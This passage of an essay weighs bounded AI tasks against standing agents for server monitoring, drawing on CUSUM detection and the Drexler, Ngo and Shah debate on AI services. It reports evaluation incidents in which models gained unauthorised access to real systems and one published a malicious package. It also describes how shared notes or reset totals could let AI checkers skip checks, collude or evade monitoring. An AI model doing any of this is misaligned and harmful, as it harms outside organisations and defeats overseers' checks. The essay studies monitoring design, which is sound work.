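| Trend review every 36 days, limit 0.5σ | 80 | 13,300 | 20,000 |
| Trend review every 36 days, limit 0.29σ | 41 | 465 | 10,300 |
| Weekly review that runs the CUSUM | 41 | about 465 | 10,300 |
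| Standing accumulator | 38 | 465 | 9,500 |
| Standing agent | 38 | 465 | 9,500 |

Keeping a record saves about 115 days. Switching to a continuous process saves three more days if it replaces a weekly review, and none if it replaces the daily running total.

Counting failures hourly instead of daily hardly helps an accumulator detect a steady shift, though the team no longer has to wait until the end of the day for a result. If the noise is independent from hour to hour, a shift of 0.5σ in the daily count is a shift of 0.5/√24, or about 0.1σ, in the hourly count. By the earlier formula, δ²/2, each hourly count adds 0.0052 of evidence on average, so 24 of them add 0.125, the same as one daily count.

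The standing agent differs from the accumulator in that it can start a repair within seconds of the alarm. But an hour's delay in repairing this fault causes only about ten failed requests, and a fault that takes 38 days to detect leaves time for someone to read an alarm. Drexler made a related point about military planning in his 2018 talk, arguing that strategy unfolds slowly enough for AI systems to offer options and leave the choice to people.

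Automatic repair also has drawbacks. With 500 servers, the CUSUM raises about one false alarm a day, and each time the agent would restart or reconfigure a healthy machine. Automatic repair could hide a real fault too. If the agent restarts a server whenever its total begins to climb, the daily counts may stay near normal while the fault gets worse, much as the thermostat kept the room at 20 degrees with a failing boiler. Someone would need a record of the restarts to see that they were becoming more frequent.

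### A review of 141,006 stored runs

In July 2026 Anthropic carried out a large but bounded review of old records. The company tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions said the models had no internet access, but some did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

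On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic began searching its stored transcripts on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The review covered 141,006 runs (Anthropic's figure, also reported by Fortune, 2026). Six of them, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the incidents.

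The review had a defined set of runs and a specific question, and it did not require a process that had monitored the models since the spring. The earliest incident dated from April, so at least 12 weeks passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusions.

This is good evidence that stored transcripts can reveal what people missed at the time, but it is weak evidence about slow drift. Each incident was visible within a single run, so a memoryless check for whether the model had reached the internet could have found it. Storing the transcripts made that check possible months later. Another company's disclosure prompted the search, and without that disclosure the transcripts might have stayed unread for longer. The account comes from Anthropic, which was discussing an independent review with the evaluation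 organisation METR, and we can't tell from it how many incidents the search missed.

The review also came too late to prevent the harm. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python programs. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's own security systems removed it. Anthropic writes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and it plans to expand its continuous monitoring of transcripts.

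### What uninterrupted running can add

To stop an hour-long harm, a check has to run during that hour. A program that read the logs every ten minutes would have run, on average, five minutes after the package appeared. If the 15 installations were spread evenly over the hour, only one or two would have happened by then, though they may well have come faster at first, since automated scanners were among the systems that installed the package. Each run of the program could still be a bounded task.

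A chain of short tasks fails when the harm is over before the next task can start. An ordinary program starts in a fraction of a second, but a language model that first has to read a long record might need a minute. Harm that takes only seconds requires something that is already running, and this is the clearest case for a process that never stops. Such a process often needs very little history. A household fuse, for example, is always on but keeps no record and has no goal. If the server fails completely, it loses about 42,000 requests an hour, some 4,000 times as many as with the slow fault, and a rule that looks only at the last few seconds can detect the failure.

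A standing agent may also be quicker at choosing new things to measure. When failures rise, it can start recording disk response times the same minute, look at the result and move on to memory use. A bounded review can add a measurement to the list that the morning program reads, but it can't see the result until the next review. If an investigation needs five new measurements, each chosen after seeing the last, weekly reviews take five weeks where an agent might take an afternoon. The team can avoid most of this delay by letting a review that finds something odd immediately start a follow-up task with its own budget and deadline. Neither arrangement can recover past values that nobody recorded.

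Some evidence is too weak to act on but worth remembering. Sometimes a single number is enough to record it, such as a CUSUM total of 4.98 with a threshold of 5. Other evidence needs a written note, such as one saying that an employee's account has been logging in at night but that the employee may be travelling. A bounded task can write the note and set a date by which another task has to resolve the question.

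The note may leave out what made the case seem suspicious. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a reply to Drexler, describes a similar difficulty with splitting up intellectual work. While writing it, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversations and reading and which changed as he wrote. He doesn't see how a service for understanding ideas would share such an impression with a separate service for writing essays. Ngo does not discuss maintenance, but an engineer who has looked after one server for years probably has an impression of it that no handover document fully conveys.

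This difficulty is smaller for an agent built on a current language model than for a person. Unless someone retrains the model, whatever it has learned about the server since it started is in its context and in any files it has written. A program can save both and give them to a fresh copy of the model, which then has the same information. If the agent runs for months, its context fills up and it has to summarise, so it loses details just as a bounded task does when it writes notes. The full difficulty would apply to models that keep adjusting their parameters as they work.

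A bounded task can search systematically for connections between signals that nobody planned to compare, which a long-running process might also notice. If the team records 200 measurements a day, a program can calculate the correlations of all 19,900 pairs overnight. With a 3σ limit, however, about 54 pairs would seem connected by chance. To get only one false connection in ten scans, the team needs a limit of about 4.6σ. At that limit, a correlation has to exceed about 0.66 to count with 36 days of data, or about 0.24 with a year of data, assuming that the values are independent from day to day. A longer record therefore makes weaker connections detectable, but a process that never stopped would have to check the same number of pairs.

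The scan can compare only what is in the record. If the server logs and building entry records are in separate systems, it will miss an administrator account that is active only when its owner is out. Either a standing agent or a review could notice this, but both would need access to the two systems. Giving a language model everything at once may not work, since the model that looked for attacks across sessions generally did better with a selected record than with the full log.

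Only responding within seconds seems to require a process that never stops. To provide the other three abilities, bounded tasks need a good record and permission to start further tasks.

### Whether a schedule and a record amount to a standing process

A critic could object that such an arrangement is itself a standing process. The clock that starts the tasks never stops, the file keeps the history between runs, and one task can start another. The whole arrangement therefore runs without a set end and retains its history, even if every program in it exits within a minute.

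The critic is largely right about the whole arrangement. The check with a running total does the same calculation as the standing accumulator and raises the same alarms. But if a clock and two numbers in a file count as a standing process, step 5 requires very little and is no reason to build a standing agent.

Drexler writes in his report that no bright line separates safe AI services from unsafe general agents. He also accepts that a large system of services would tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, as an economy does, because each part has local reasons to keep working. He calls these tendencies *tropisms*, after the way plants grow towards light, and distinguishes them from the plans of an agent. The server's checks persist in this sense, because the firm restarts the clock if it fails, but no part of the arrangement plans how to stop the firm from switching it off.

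The objection becomes stronger if the tasks include planning. In the comments on AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's (2019) LessWrong summary of Drexler's report, Wei Dai asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. Shah answered that the result would still differ from an agent trained as a whole towards one long-term goal, because the combined system's aims would depend on what people asked the planner to do, and they could review each plan before the second service carried it out. He agreed that this does not clearly solve any major problem.

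Ngo thinks the danger lies in the overseer that coordinates the services. To combine them for new tasks, it would need a broad understanding of the world, and it "would probably require arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out and monitor complex plans. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer itself out of bounded services. In that case, Ngo says, they really disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one. He also expects people to be removed from decisions for the sake of efficiency, until one consolidated system makes them all, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

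The five designs coordinate their bounded checks with only a clock, which does no planning. They therefore show that detecting a slow shift doesn't require the kind of overseer Ngo describes, but they don't settle whether more complex work does. Deciding when to replace 500 servers, in what order and with what, while customers keep using them, is closer to what he has in mind. A yearly planning task could read last year's plan and revise it, as Drexler would presumably suggest, but the server example is no evidence that this would work as well as having one planner follow the project throughout.

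Shah doubts that services would remain competitive even at ordinary tasks. He expects systems of separate services to come first, and integrated systems to replace them gradually once there is enough data and computing power. He bases this on computer vision and language processing, where systems trained as a whole had overtaken those that people built from separate parts. In emails that Shah quotes, Drexler replied that agents only seem more integrated and efficient because hiding their mechanisms in an opaque box creates an "illusion of simplicity".

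Both sides were predicting in 2019 how AI would develop, and neither offered measurements from maintenance work. An integrated system could gain little on the 0.5σ shift, because a CUSUM tuned to that size detects it in about 30 days, and by Lorden's criterion no rule that uses the same counts can do better. Shah's prediction matters more for faults where nobody knows in advance what to measure or how to combine the evidence.

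### What one run can pass to the next

A different objection is that records weaken the limits that made separate tasks attractive. Without a record, a task's work stops when the task ends. If a task can leave a note, it can influence later tasks, and a long series of them could work toward something that no single task could finish.

Drexler's own safety arguments rely partly on the absence of memory. He points out that digital systems store memory separately, so designers can have a system perform a task without letting it learn from one task to the next. They can also restart it from a saved state to control what it retains. He argues that AI systems which check one another's answers are unlikely to collude if, among other conditions, each is a fixed copy that handles every problem without information about earlier ones. Collusion becomes easier when the same systems make repeated decisions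 that all of them can observe. Drexler was writing about systems that answer questions, but maintenance checkers that share a notes file would also lose this protection.

Drexler stressed that a trained system need not keep learning during use. Shah replies that this misses the usual worry, which is about systems that learn or plan during use. He adds that even an ordinary trained system might do so if it has access to external memory, and a notes file is external memory.

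A record can do damage even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a language model checks a server's disks and keeps free-form notes. On one run it is short of time and writes "disk 7 verified, skip" without checking the disk. The next run skips the disk and repeats the note, and after a month thirty entries list disk 7 as verified though it was never checked. An intruder who can write to the file could add the same note on purpose.

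The risk depends partly on how much a record can hold. The two CUSUM totals, saved to two decimal places, can each take about 500 values below the threshold of 5, so together they hold about 18 bits. A notes file of 10,000 characters at 8 bits each can hold 80,000 bits, enough for detailed instructions. An ordinary program calculates the totals, so a language model in the same run cannot influence them. Anyone with the saved counts can also recalculate them.

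Suspicions can also be stored in a small record with fixed fields. Each entry could name one of 500 machines, one of 200 measurements, a direction (up or down) and an expiry date within the next 90 days. There is no field for instructions. An entry takes about 24 bits, so fifty take about 1,200. A program can reject any entry with a value outside the permitted lists and delete entries when they expire, and a person can read all fifty in a few minutes.

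Even a small record can be unsafe. A single bit that means "disk 7 has passed" is enough to make a later run skip that disk, so how later runs may use an entry matters more than its size. One useful rule is that an entry can add a check but never remove one. Under this rule, a run that recorded false suspicions could still waste later runs' time, but it couldn't exempt a machine from inspection.

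CUSUM totals don't follow this rule, because they can fall as well as rise. If an intruder resets the total to zero every night, the CUSUM raises an alarm only when a single day is at least 5.5σ above the mean, which makes it much worse than the plain 3σ rule. To prevent this, the team can store the daily counts where programs can add entries but not change them, and have each run recalculate the total from the counts. The team can also keep running the memoryless check. It is slow to detect small shifts, but it never reads the record, so false entries can't affect it, and it keeps part of the system as free of history as Drexler recommends.

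These restrictions may make the record less useful. Ngo argues that if people must specify, or even just understand, how the parts of an AI system communicate, the system will be "very uncompetitive" with one that learns its own methods. A form with four fields is a restriction of this kind. It loses nothing useful when one number contains all the history that the best rule needs, as with the CUSUM, but it could lose a good deal when the useful clue is a detail that has no field.

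The experiments with AI maintenance agents give only a rough idea of how much is lost by giving up free text. In tests by Yang and colleagues, free-text lessons from earlier repairs helped the agents only slightly, so the loss might be small in that kind of work. But those agents were repairing declarations rather than following a suspicion over several months, and Yang and colleagues did not test a record with fixed fields.
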